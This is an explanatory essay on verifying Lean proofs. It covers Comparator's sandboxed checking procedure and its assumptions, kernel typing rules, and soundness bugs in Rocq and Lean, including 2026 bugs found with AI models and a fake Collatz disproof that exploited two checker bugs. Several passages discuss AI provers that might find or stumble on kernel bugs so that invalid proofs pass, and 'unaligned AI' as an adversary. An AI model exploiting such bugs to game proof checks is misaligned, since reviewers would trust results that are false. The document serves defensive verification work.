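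SafeVerify has two limits. It trusts the files that a submission imports, and it can read a submission only after the user has compiled it. Malicious code in the submission could therefore attack the computer during compilation, before the check begins. The documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox, a restricted environment that prevents a program from affecting the rest of the machine.

### How Comparator checks a proof

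Comparator builds the sandbox into the procedure. The documentation of Lean's *Comparator* describes the process, which runs as follows:

1. The user writes a challenge file that contains the trusted statement with `sorry` as its proof, and a configuration file that names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms. The untrusted author supplies a solution file, which repeats the statement and adds a proof.
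2. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox that a Linux program called landrun creates. Code in this sandbox can read any file, but it can write only to the project's build directory and to the system's device files.
3. A program called lean4export turns the compiled challenge into an export file. It runs in a tighter sandbox, which cannot write to the build directory either.
4. Comparator compiles and exports the solution in the same way. The author's metaprograms run during this compilation and at no other time.
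5. Outside the sandbox, Comparator compares the two exported statements. It follows each one down through every definition it uses and requires all of them to be the same in both files. It always includes the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially.
6. Comparator checks that the proof uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones.
7. Comparator replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user has asked for it, has Nanoda check the solution too.

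By the fifth step the author's code has stopped running and only data remains. A metaprogram can still put a false theorem into the compiled solution, but the theorem's exported proof is invalid, so the kernel rejects it. If the solution redefines +, the exported statement refers to the new operation and no longer matches the challenge.

The export file also protects Comparator itself. When Lean loads an `.olean` file, it maps the contents directly into memory and follows the pointers it finds there, so a malformed file could compromise the program that loads it. Comparator never loads `.olean` files and instead reads the export file, which it can validate as it goes. Lean's developers say they know of no need to sandbox the trusted challenge, but they do it anyway because it adds little overhead.

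Comparator's guarantee is weaker when a challenge asks the author to supply a definition as well as a proof. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge that leaves a proposition blank and asks for a proof that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but an author could fill the blank with the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, because the definition has the right name and type and the proof is valid. Lean's developers therefore require a further check of every such solution, possibly by a person.

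### What Comparator assumes

Comparator's guarantee depends on six stated assumptions.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The user controls or trusts the build configuration and everything the challenge imports | A tampered library changes the statement's meaning in both files, and the comparison still succeeds |
| The user has not already compiled the solution or other hostile files | The author's code may have rewritten the challenge, so Comparator checks a different theorem |
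| landrun and lean4export are installed where Comparator looks for them | Comparator cannot run, or it runs an impostor whose output means nothing |
| landrun works, and the solution cannot escape from it | The author's code can reach the challenge, the checking tools and the reported result |
| Lean's kernel is correct or, with Nanoda switched on, at least one of the two is | An invalid proof passes |
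| The user runs Comparator from an ordinary account | The author's code may have an administrator's powers, with more ways around the sandbox and more to damage |

The sandbox, landrun, has a vulnerability that the forthcoming Linux 7.1 will fix. Until then, users have to start Comparator through an additional command that blocks it. Users who don't want to depend on landrun can have the solution compiled elsewhere and copy over the finished build directory, so that Comparator doesn't need to run the author's code.

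The assumption that Lean's kernel is sound has also failed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) distinguishes kernel bugs that only a metaprogram in the same process can exploit from those that can still be exploited after a proof is exported. Bugs of the second kind could let an invalid proof past Comparator unless Nanoda or another external checker also ran.

Comparator's own code has to be right too, and so does the statement in the challenge.

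### Who used Comparator, and why others did not

Lean's developers created the repository for Comparator in June 2025. That October, the documentation, Lean's *Comparator* (2025), included a warning that nobody had yet tested the tool independently, and the tool supported only Lean's own kernel. In late December, Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, asked people who were publishing AI-written proofs whether they used it, and nobody who replied was using it regularly. Boris Alexeev, who had worked on many Erdős problems with AI, checked his proofs by hand or with a script he called "definitely easily exploitable". Thomas Zhu said that the team behind Seed-Prover, ByteDance's AI prover, had used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify. Their software checked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, but it compared the proved theorem with the original statement only for final results.

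Part of the reason was inconvenience. landrun requires Linux and the programming language Go, which Rute called onerous because nothing else in Lean needs them. The exporter also has to match the user's version of Lean. James Hanson tried to set Comparator up on 2 January 2026 and ran into repeated errors. He got it working about 13 hours after his first question by going back to an older release. A few days later Kim Morrison published matching versions of the tools and said that future Lean releases would do the same automatically.

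Alexeev was also put off by the rule against compiling the solution first, since he often worked on a solution over a long time, compiling as he went. Chris Henson suggested deleting the build directory or starting from a fresh copy of the project. A fresh copy helps only if the trusted challenge comes from somewhere the author's code could not reach. Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator, confirmed that the rule guards against code that changes files on the computer, and deleting the build directory doesn't undo such changes.

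Rute thought that users who weren't dealing with a hostile author could break the rule and still benefit, because they would have the statement in a short file and the proof would be thoroughly checked. That seems right for someone in Alexeev's position. Rute also thought that the AI systems of the time couldn't carry out attacks of this kind. Lean's developers have become more cautious about AI. An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference gave proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions as examples of when to use Comparator, and the developers have since added "unaligned AI".

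Tools that compare statements sometimes reject good proofs. While Lean elaborates a theorem, it may create small helper definitions, name them automatically, and reuse one if it already exists. An extra lemma earlier in the solution can therefore give a helper a different name from the one in the challenge. Eric Wieser pointed out in Patel's thread that identical text in two files can produce different formal statements for this reason. Zhu's team also had some wrong rejections, which they inspected by hand, when a standard header they placed above a theorem changed how Lean elaborated it. Rute's May 2025 requirements for a comparison tool allowed some wrong rejections but no wrong acceptances. Wrong acceptances are worse because a person can investigate a rejected proof but has no reason to look again at an accepted one.

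Speed matters to companies that check many proofs. Axiom Math offers a fast checking service, *verify proof*, but acknowledges in its documentation that a creative adversary could use metaprograms to make invalid proofs appear valid. The company does not expect to fix this, and it refers users with untrusted code to slower tools that run proofs in isolation. It has offered one such tool itself, the *comparator* service, which it described as slower and more thorough. That service worked only with Lean 4.21.0, so proofs written for other releases could fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

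### Comparator as the only judge

Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization, lean-eval, consists of difficult problems and in 2026 uses Comparator as its only judge. It doesn't score solutions on readability or reusability.

The set-up addresses several complaints from the previous winter. According to Lean's instructions for participants, the copy of Lean that lean-eval uses already includes Comparator, the exporter and Nanoda, all from the same release, so their versions cannot clash. Another Linux sandbox program, bubblewrap, has replaced landrun, but lean-eval still requires Linux. Nanoda is no longer optional, so a solution has to pass both kernels' checks.

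Other parts of the design protect Comparator's assumptions. Participants write their proofs in their own files and are not supposed to edit the benchmark's files, which include the challenge, the configuration and a short file that connects the proof to the challenge. Before Comparator starts, lean-eval removes the participant's directories from the places where the computer looks for programs, so a submission cannot substitute a fake exporter. Solutions may import certain additional libraries, but problem statements may not, which keeps those libraries out of the part that everyone has to trust. The service also archives each new submission before evaluating it and records the Lean and benchmark versions used, so the organisers can rerun old submissions if somebody later finds a bug in one of the kernels.

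Much of what must still be trusted is in the problem statements. The organisers review new problems carefully, but they prepared many of the existing ones with help from AI systems, including Claude Code and Codex. lean-eval also supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. Automatic tests confirm that every statement compiles under both versions, but they do not check that it means the same thing in both.

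## What a kernel checks and where kernels go wrong

By the end of Comparator's procedure, the author's code has stopped running and the statement and axioms match the challenge. A kernel still has to decide whether the proof is valid. It reads the export file as a long series of declarations (definitions, theorems, axioms and data types), checks each one, and adds the ones it accepts to its environment.

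ammkrn sets out the procedure for Lean. A few checks apply to every declaration. Its name must be new, for instance, and its stated type must really be a type. Lean treats propositions as types too: the number 2 has the type `Nat`, and a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 has the type 2 + 2 = 4. Working out what a proof term proves therefore means finding its type.

### Working out what a term proves

Proof terms consist of a few kinds of expression, and the kernel has a rule for finding the type of each. The rule for applying a function does most of the work:

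```text
f : (x : A) → B x    and    a : A    give    f a : B a
```

A theorem about all natural numbers is a function of this kind. If `f` proves n + 0 = n for every n, then `f 7` proves 7 + 0 = 7. Similarly, applying a proof of "if P then Q" to a proof of P gives a proof of Q. Before accepting the result, the kernel must check that the argument has the type the function expects. If it skipped this check, an author could prove anything by applying `False.elim` to a proof of 1 = 1 instead of a proof of `False`.

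When a term refers to an earlier theorem by name, the kernel looks up the type it recorded for that theorem. It finds only declarations it has already accepted, so a proof cannot use the theorem it is meant to prove. Lean lets programmers write circular definitions such as `unsafe def y : Nat := y`, but does not allow them in proofs.

### Deciding whether two expressions are equal

The type that the kernel finds often differs in form from the type it expects, as 2 + 2 = 2 + 2 differs from 2 + 2 = 4. Broekhoff (2025), in *Don’t trust, verify*, gives the rule that bridges the difference, where ≡ stands for equality by definition:

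```text
e : α    and    α ≡ β    give    e : β
```

The kernel tests for this equality mainly by computing. It substitutes arguments into functions, so that `(fun x => x + 1) 2` becomes `2 + 1`. It also replaces names with their definitions and evaluates recursive functions. If it treated 0 and 1 as equal, it would accept the reflexivity proof of 0 = 0 as a proof of 0 = 1, even though Lean can also prove that 0 ≠ 1.

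Lean also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. Broekhoff's example is the number 5 paired with a proof that it is less than 10. Two such pairs are equal even if their proofs are different.

Computing both sides in full would often take far too long. ammkrn describes how Lean's kernel records each name's height, the number of layers of definitions beneath it. If one expression has height 12 and the other has height 10, the kernel unfolds the taller one first, since the two may soon match. If both sides become applications of the same function, it tries comparing the arguments. It also stores the results of comparisons, and using an "equal" stored for a different pair of expressions would be as bad as a wrong computation.

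Broekhoff explains why equality by definition is undecidable, using an expression built from a given program. The expression keeps unfolding while the program runs and reaches a fixed value if the program stops. A kernel that could always decide whether the expression equals that value could also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Lean's algorithm therefore misses some equalities that its theory permits. It can find that a equals b and b equals c, but fail to find that a equals c. It can even accept a term and reject a simplified version of the same term. These missed equalities may frustrate someone with a valid proof, but they cannot make an invalid proof pass.

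### Universe levels and Girard's paradox

If `Nat` is a type, it should have a type itself, and so should the type of `Nat`. Lean arranges types in levels called universes:

```text
Sort n : Sort (n + 1)
```

`Sort 0` contains the propositions, and `Sort 1` contains ordinary data types such as `Nat`. Each universe belongs to the next one up, and no universe contains itself.

Levels matter because a theory with a type of all types, including itself, is inconsistent, as Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972. His paradox adapts an older one about well-orderings, which are orderings where every non-empty collection has a first element. Of any two well-orderings, one is at least as long as the other. Arranging all the well-orderings by length gives a new well-ordering that is longer than each of its members. If the new ordering is one of its own members, it is longer than itself, which is impossible.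 With levels, the well-orderings in one universe form a well-ordering that belongs to the next universe up, so it is not one of its own members.

The kernel calculates the level of every type in a proof. A function type usually gets the higher of its input's and output's levels. The exception is a function type whose output is a proposition, such as "for every x, P(x)", which is itself a proposition however large the range of x. Levels can contain variables, so that one definition works in every universe. The kernel must then check that a comparison such as u ≤ max(u, v) holds for all values of u and v. In difficult cases, it checks separately the case where a variable is zero and the case where it is at least one.

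An error of one level is enough to bring the paradox back. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, which records that versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 of the system, then called Coq, simplified the level "Set + 2" to "Set + 1". The proof of `False` that demonstrated the bug used Hurkens's paradox, a shorter version of Girard's.

### Inductive types and their recursors

Most data types in Lean are inductive, which means that the author lists the ways to construct a value, such as zero and successor for the natural numbers. From this list the kernel generates a recursor, the one general tool for defining functions on the type and for proving things about it. For natural numbers the recursor obeys two equations:

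```text
rec z s 0        =  z
rec z s (n + 1)  =  s n (rec z s n)
```

Here z is the result for 0, and s computes the result for n + 1 from n and the result for n. If the results are proofs, this is proof by induction.

The kernel checks each constructor before it generates the recursor. For example, a constructor for lists must produce a list. A constructor's argument types must also fit within the new type's universe, unless the new type is a proposition. A data type whose values can contain any type from `Sort 1` must therefore be in `Sort 2` or above. Otherwise an author could pack a large universe into a small one and recover Girard's paradox.

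The positivity condition blocks a different contradiction. It forbids a constructor from taking as input a function whose own input is the type being defined. Lean rejects this declaration for that reason:

```lean
inductive Bad : Type where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

Suppose Lean allowed the type `Bad`. Each value of `Bad` would contain a function that turns any value of `Bad` into a proof of `False`. Applying the function inside a value b to b itself would prove `False`, so `Bad` could not have any values. But this argument is itself a function from `Bad` to `False`, which is what `mk` needs to construct a value of `Bad`. Applying the function to that value would then prove `False`.

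Propositions need a further restriction because of proof irrelevance. If P and Q are both true, "P or Q" can be proved from P or from Q, and Lean treats the two proofs as equal. A recursor that could return 0 for the proof from P and 1 for the proof from Q would make 0 equal to 1. So for most propositions, the kernel generates a recursor that can produce only proofs. It makes an exception for propositions such as equalities, whose proofs contain no information beyond the statement.

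### Recursion that never ends

A logic that accepted the function definition f(n) = f(n) + 1 would be inconsistent, because f(0) would be a number equal to its own successor, and `False` would follow. A program with this definition would just run forever. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a fault in Rocq, fixed in version 9.2.0, that led to this same contradiction.

Lean's kernel has no general recursion, only recursors. The recursor for natural numbers, for example, goes from n + 1 to n until it reaches 0. The elaborator has to translate recursive definitions into this form. Rocq's kernel allows functions to call themselves directly and relies on a guard checker to confirm that the argument gets structurally smaller with each call. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, says that the guard checker has caused soundness bugs. Version 9.1 of Rocq repaired another fault in it that had led to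 inconsistencies, and Rocq (2025) lists this repair first among the version's main changes. Lean's kernel needs no guard checker, but it needs more complicated code to generate recursors, and Carneiro thinks it is too early to say which approach is simpler.

### Inconsistent rules, missing checks and faulty shortcuts

A kernel can accept a proof of `False` even if its programmers implemented its rules correctly, because the rules themselves may be inconsistent. In Rocq, the rule about which recursive functions the kernel should allow contradicted an assumption in the library for sets, that equivalent propositions are equal. Lean has the same principle as one of its three standard axioms. According to Coq's list, the conflict dated from version 6.1, when the library first appeared, and lasted until the developers tightened the rule in October 2014. A second checker that correctly implemented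 the old rules would have accepted the same contradiction.

More often the rules are fine, but the code omits a check. Between versions 8.2 and 8.4, Rocq computed certain conditions on universe levels but did not save them in the compiled file, so other files that used the results could violate those conditions. A developer, Tassi, found the fault by running coqchk, Rocq's separate checker for compiled files, on a large mathematical library. According to the list, an author could have triggered this bug by accident. coqchk didn't have the bug, so in this case rechecking the files was enough to expose the error.

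A kernel can also go wrong by taking a shortcut that gives a different result from the rules. Suppose fast multiplication kept only the last 64 binary digits of each result. It would compute 2³² × 2³² as 0, while Lean can prove from the definition that a product of positive numbers is positive. Together, these results would prove `False`. Rocq's fast evaluators have had faults of this kind. One evaluator could confuse two constructors if a type had more than 256 of them. Another translated two different names into the same name, so it could treat truth and falsity as identical.

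Fast arithmetic is also valid only if the operation called "addition" in the export file really is addition. Lean's kernel can compare a few basic declarations, such as those for quotients, with copies built into its code. ammkrn says the full definitions of the arithmetic operations are too complex for this, and that the Lean community had not settled on another solution. Comparator addresses the problem for its users by requiring the arithmetic declarations to match those in the trusted challenge.

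### Why kernels grow

Shortcuts like these exist because following the rules literally can be too slow. Lean defines one million as the result of applying the successor function to zero a million times. Written out this way, the product of two ten-digit numbers can require about 10²⁰ applications, which is more than any computer could store. Lean 4's kernel therefore represents numbers compactly and has built-in procedures for addition, multiplication, division and several other operations.

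Carneiro also lists support for nested types among the additions to the kernel in Lean 4. An example of a nested type is a tree in which each node contains a list of smaller trees. Lean 3 translated these types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel, but the translation was slow and did not work for every nested type. Lean 4 therefore moved the work into the kernel, which rewrites the declaration as a group of simpler types, checks them and converts the result back. A mistake in the translation can now be a soundness bug, whereas in Lean 3 it could at worst produce the wrong definition or an error message, because the kernel still checked the simpler types.

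A convenience feature caused similar problems in Rocq. On 23 May 2006 a developer added template polymorphism, which lets a type such as "list" take on the universe level of its contents, so that authors rarely need to think about levels. According to Coq's list of critical bugs, four came from this feature. The developers fixed one in 2011, another in 2014 and the last two in 2019.

HOL Light's kernel contains almost none of this machinery. Its logic has no universe levels, its kernel does not compare expressions by running computations, and programs outside the kernel construct inductive types. Metamath, another proof system, has an even simpler checker. At each step it substitutes expressions for the variables in an earlier statement and confirms that the result matches, symbol by symbol. It also enforces some restrictions on which variables may overlap. The axioms of logic and set theory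 are in the file it checks rather than in the program, and people have written complete Metamath checkers in a few hundred lines of code.

Small kernels make proofs longer or slower to check. Lean's kernel can confirm 2 + 2 = 4 from a single use of reflexivity, but a Metamath proof has to spell out each step of the calculation. The difference matters most for large computations, which are also the reason for much of the fast code in Lean and Rocq.

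### The record before 2026

Coq's list, in the edition for version 8.20.0, is the most detailed public record of such errors. It covers bugs found since version 8.0, which came out in 2004, and has entries for 49 fixed bugs and 6 unfixed ones. The fixed bugs fall into these groups:

| Part of the system | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Evaluators that compute in order to compare expressions | 19 |
| Universe levels | 7 |
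| Basic typing rules | 6 |
| Conflicts with axioms or specifications in the library | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Built-in access to the fields of records | 3 |
| Side effects, reporting of unsafe settings, and file loading | 3 |

This is between two and three a year over the twenty years to version 8.20. But 15 of the 19 evaluator bugs affected only the two fast evaluators, which coqchk doesn't use. Without those 15, the library conflicts, and the bugs in reporting and file loading, 26 bugs remain, or slightly more than one a year.

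Lean 3, released in 2017, had a better record. Carneiro says that nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its entire release history. In 2022, a year before Lean 4's official release, a soundness bug was found in the Lean 4 kernel's arithmetic for large numbers, one of the features Lean 3 lacked. Nanoda, which has its own code for large numbers, did not have the bug. By 2024 Carneiro was writing of "some soundness bugs" in Lean 4 and blaming them on the additions made for performance.

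These figures depend on how long and how hard people have looked for bugs, as well as on how many bugs there were, so they don't show that Lean 3 was far safer than Rocq. Four developers, Gaëtan Gilbert, Pierre-Marie Pédrot, Maxime Dénès and Guillaume Melquiond, helped find 31 of the 49 fixed bugs on Rocq's list. Without their work the list would be much shorter, but Rocq would be less safe. Lean 3's simpler kernel probably did help, and it had received some scrutiny, since people had written several independent checkers for it. But Lean 3 had been out for only six years when Lean 4 replaced it, less than half as long as Rocq's last template polymorphism bugs went unfixed.

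Coq's list is also incomplete. An older edition was labeled preliminary and ended with old bugs that nobody had classified as critical or harmless.

A kernel's record is better evidence about declarations from honest authors than about those from attackers. If honest authors had sent a kernel a million declarations and none had triggered a soundness bug, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million declarations of that kind would trigger one, assuming somebody would have noticed. That bound doesn't apply to declarations that an attacker has chosen because they are unusual. Carneiro observes that soundness bugs tend to occur where testing is thin because the developer never considered that the error could happen.

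Rocq's developers mostly assessed how dangerous bugs are when the people writing proofs are honest. They estimated the risk for many of the bugs on their list and described several as unlikely to occur "by chance". One unfixed bug is that coqchk doesn't check Rocq's built-in operations thoroughly enough. The developers list its risk as "none" because exploiting it requires a specially crafted file.

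## Kernel bugs found with the help of AI systems

A bug that only a specially crafted file can trigger is harmless until someone writes such a file. In early 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs in proof checkers. The search produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and exposed two bugs in Nanoda. For Rocq, this one experiment found about as many bugs as are ordinarily added to its public list in three years.

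What it found in Lean is less clear. De Moura says that it produced no proof of `False` in Lean's official kernel, while Stérin's notes list Lean bugs as "acknowledged or fixed". The two accounts conflict only if one of the listed bugs let an invalid proof through the official kernel. Most faults in a system of Lean's size have nothing to do with soundness, and even a fault in the kernel may only make it crash or reject a valid proof. By the end of July, though, other people working with AI systems had found bugs that let invalid proofs through the official kernel.

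### A bug that could not reach Comparator

Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July 2026, fixed a soundness bug (issue #14484) that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug concerned free variables. To check a claim about every number n, the kernel replaces n with a temporary placeholder, called a free variable, and checks the rest of the claim. The placeholder has meaning only during that check, so a finished declaration should never contain one. According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, which are definitions that the kernel never unfolds. A metaprogram could exploit this gap to get a proof of `False` accepted.

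The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for the version, code in that position already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new ability. The bug did not affect Comparator's users, because Comparator gives the kernel only an export file, whose format cannot represent free variables.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

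Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception. Kumar's purported disproof contained no `sorry`, Lean reported that it used no axioms, and both Lean's kernel and Nanoda accepted it.

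The refutation was a demonstration. In the discussion of *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Max says that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to help launch his company, whose product relies on Candle, a verified checker that Kumar co-wrote. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. A short refutation of a famous conjecture attracts suspicion at once, which made the cheating easy to spot. Someone could have used the same bug to fake a proof of a dull lemma that nobody had reason to doubt.

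On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the trick to the kernel, removed everything about Collatz, and reported a small proof of `False` as issue #14576. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour. Lean developer Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and the fix went into Lean 4.32.2. De Moura published a postmortem on 1 August. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes it at length.

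The fault was in the kernel's treatment of nested types. Here is a legitimate example:

```lean
structure Tagged (label : Nat) (α : Type) where
  value : α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 7 Tree → Tree
```

`Tagged 7 Tree` is a box labeled 7 that contains one tree. The label is a phantom parameter because it is part of the box's type but does not affect the contents. `Tree` is nested because one of its constructors takes a box containing a tree.

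When Lean 4's kernel rewrites this declaration as simpler types, it makes a copy of `Tagged` that holds a `Tree` and checks the copy and `Tree` together. The copy has a field for the tree but does not contain the label 7, so the kernel never checked the label. This is harmless here because 7 is a natural number, as `Tagged` requires. But the kernel would also have accepted a label that broke the typing rules, and an author could use such an expression to prove `False`.

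The postmortem calls this an implementation bug and not a hole in Lean's theory. The rules did require the check, and Lean's elaborator performed it, so nobody could have triggered the bug by writing ordinary source code. A metaprogram had to send the declaration straight to the kernel. In Lean 3, which rewrote nested types outside the kernel, the same mistake could not have let an invalid proof through. Paulson called his commentary, on his blog Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, and this bug is a good reason to ask. (He was not gloating, he wrote, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant he created, as well.)

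Comparator, which had stopped Hulin's bug, did not stop this one. The malformed declaration is plain data, so it survives export, and a proof exploiting it would have the right statement and axioms. Only Lean's kernel, which had the bug, was left to reject the proof. Lean's release notes (2026) for 4.32.2 warn that an attacker could exploit the bug even against someone using Comparator.

Jonathan Brossard, a security researcher, independently confirmed the bug. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a proof of 0 = 1 that Lean 4.31.0 accepted with its checks at their strictest. Lean listed no axioms for the proof, and leanchecker, which reruns the same kernel, accepted it too. Brossard says the bug affected every version of Lean 4 until then, so it had probably been there for years. He also complained that the Lean project had no security policy and no private channel for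 reporting vulnerabilities. He advised organisations that rely on Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel.

### Why Nanoda accepted it too

The copy of Nanoda that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old. It checked the position that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection is an expression that takes a numbered field out of a structure and includes the name of the structure it is meant for, and the old Nanoda did not check that name. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean. Kumar's proof passed both checkers because its bad expression was in a position that Lean's kernel skipped and was of a kind that the old Nanoda wrongly accepted.

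According to the postmortem, the two bugs fit together so closely because the proof was built that way. It is still unclear how its builder came to use the Nanoda bug just as Chen was reporting it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available, so different people found them at about the same time.

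Whether the model had read Chen's report affects how much protection an up-to-date checker offers. If it had, it discovered at most one of the two bugs and copied the other, and users could have protected themselves by updating Nanoda promptly. If it found both bugs itself, it was able to find faults in two separately written programs and exploit them with a single proof. An up-to-date checker offers much less protection against a model that can do that. Kumar's recollection and Breitner's hypothesis cannot settle the question, but a log of what the model read while working might.

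Lean's developers concluded that a second kernel still helps, because the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's reimplementation of the kernel in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel. Its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code and lacked the same check.

### The August repairs

De Moura's response to the report, as Brossard quotes it, began, "This is going to keep happening," and more bugs were found. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to improve the kernel's soundness or robustness. Five repaired definite soundness bugs, and another closed a possible one. The other six tightened checks that nobody was known to have exploited. The list includes Hulin's bug and Kumar's but does not include who found the others, so it is unclear whether AI systems helped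 find them.

Besides Kumar's bug, one of the five could get past Comparator if Lean's kernel was the only one running. In that bug, the kernel sometimes failed to detect that a complicated universe level could equal 0, the level of propositions. The kernel has to detect propositions to restrict what an author may extract from their proofs. Another of the five let an author's names clash with names the kernel generates while rewriting nested types. One of the precautionary changes made Lean's kernel compare the structure names in projections, the names Nanoda had failed to verify.

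Eleven days later, Lean 4.33.1 removed three more ways to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found and reported all three with the help of the company's internal models. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 describe the work as AI adversarial testing.

The most instructive of the three, #14806, arose because the kernel's result for an equality check could depend on which comparisons it had made before. The kernel sometimes misses that a equals c even though it accepts that a equals b and b equals c. That is harmless if it misses the equality every time. But the kernel also stored successful comparisons by merging equal expressions into groups, so if it had already compared a with b and b with c, it would accept that a equals c. Each result was defensible on its own, since "yes" was right in theory and "no" was only a missed equality. The attack made the kernel use both results while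 building a single recursor. The recursor's stated type then disagreed with the rule for computing its results, which made `False` provable. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for 4.33.1, an OpenAI agent turned the bug into two distinct exploits. Nanoda rejected both.

Nanoda did accept the false proof that used the next bug, #14807. Lean's kernel has a function that decides whether a type is a proposition. If the function could not work out the type's universe, it returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression. The kernel then did not apply the rule against extracting data from proofs. Without that rule, proof irrelevance makes different pieces of data equal. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have the bug. Their first repair to Lean's own kernel missed an older copy of the same test in another part of the kernel, and they had to fix that copy separately.

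One exploit of this kind is now a public test, Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*. The 276-kilobyte file can make a kernel's checks inconsistent about whether a type is a proposition. Versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 of the official kernel accepted it, but the current version rejects it.

Selsam's remaining bug, #14838, was in Lean's runtime rather than the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, so a program that created billions of references to one object could make it overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to make the kernel read freed memory, and from there reach a proof of `False`. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected. Gopinathan had found a different memory error in the runtime in April, which he describes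 in *Who watches the watchers* on his site, kirancodes.me. Lean 4.33.1 also stopped using old versions of the arithmetic library GMP, which had bugs that could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases.

Other changes were meant to catch bugs that nobody had found yet. The kernel generates a recursor for each inductive type, and it used to install the recursor without checking it. It now checks the recursor's type and that each computation rule produces a result of the expected type. These checks make the kernel bigger, but they can only reject declarations, so a logical mistake in them might block a valid proof but could not make an invalid one pass.

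Max said it was unclear whether OpenAI had found all the bugs it reported by looking for them, or whether models had found some by accident while being trained to prove theorems. The phrase "adversarial testing" suggests a deliberate search. But if even one of the bugs came up in ordinary training, a prover can reach a kernel bug without anyone asking it to, and b, the chance that a search ends with the checker accepting an invalid proof, is not negligible for such a prover.

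### Are the bugs running out?

Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers released fixes for eight definite soundness bugs, counting the one in the runtime. Such bugs were found much less often before 2026. In 2024, for example, Carneiro reported that he had found one while working to verify the kernel. The sceptical paper *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) attributes the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs" to the mathematician Terence Tao. It argues that as more theorems build on machine-checked lemmas, one undetected defect can do unlimited damage downstream.

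These bugs pose a limited danger to existing mathematics. According to the Lean Language Reference, Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input and do not matter to people who only process their own code. If an older theorem did depend on one of the repaired bugs, rechecking it with the new kernel would reveal the problem. The damage from a bug lasts only until the bug is found, so it matters how many remain undiscovered.

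One interpretation of the summer's discoveries is that kernels contain a limited number of bugs and are running out of them. A kernel is a program of limited size, and each repair lasts unless somebody undoes it, which public tests make hard to do unnoticed. Thomas defends his bet with a version of this argument. He says that only so many kinds of thing can happen inside Lean, and that a more capable model does not get more places to hide an exploit. Several of the bugs also involved inductive types, which Thomas calls a vulnerable spot, and a developer who knows where the weak code is can rewrite it. The release record fits this interpretation too, though only over a short period. The notes for Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, describe three routes to `False`, the same three that 4.33.1 had already closed.

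The other reading is that bugs are found when searchers become good enough to find them. If de Moura's account of Stérin's experiment is right, Claude Opus 4.6 found no soundness bug in Lean's official kernel, although Kumar's bug was there all along. People using later models found it and several more within the year. Gopinathan had argued in April that the cost of discovering security bugs was collapsing. The bugs people found also seem to have become harder to spot. Hulin's and Kumar's were plain omissions, which a careful reader might have noticed by going through the code line by line. Finding #14806 required seeing that two answers, each acceptable alone, were dangerous together.

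That comparison is suggestive, but the searches differed in more than the model used. Stérin divided his attention among several checkers, while Selsam worked at a company with far more computing power and models that outsiders could not use. Lean's notes credit Kumar himself with discovering his bug, and it is unclear from the public accounts how much of the work the model did. By August, many people also had a reason to look for kernel bugs because they had heard about one.

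A lull in new reports would not show which reading is correct. In an invented example, a kernel has ten bugs that a certain model finds after 100 hours of search on average, and ten more that take it 10,000 hours each on average. After 500 hours, the model has probably found all of the easier bugs and at most one of the harder ones. Discoveries nearly stop, and the developers might conclude that the kernel is almost free of bugs when about half of them remain. A model that searches a hundred times faster would then find most of the rest in another 500 hours. Roughly the same pattern will occur in any kernel whose bugs vary widely in how hard they are to find.

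To tell the readings apart, somebody would have to hold the kernel fixed and vary the searcher.

| Experiment on one old version of the kernel | Expected if the stock is nearly used up | Expected if strength is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Give a new model the same budget as an old one | It finds little that people have not already reported | It finds bugs that nobody has reported |
| Give the old model a much larger budget | It finds most of the bugs that newer models found | It still misses most of them |
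| Compare searches by separate teams | They mostly find the same bugs | Each team finds different ones |

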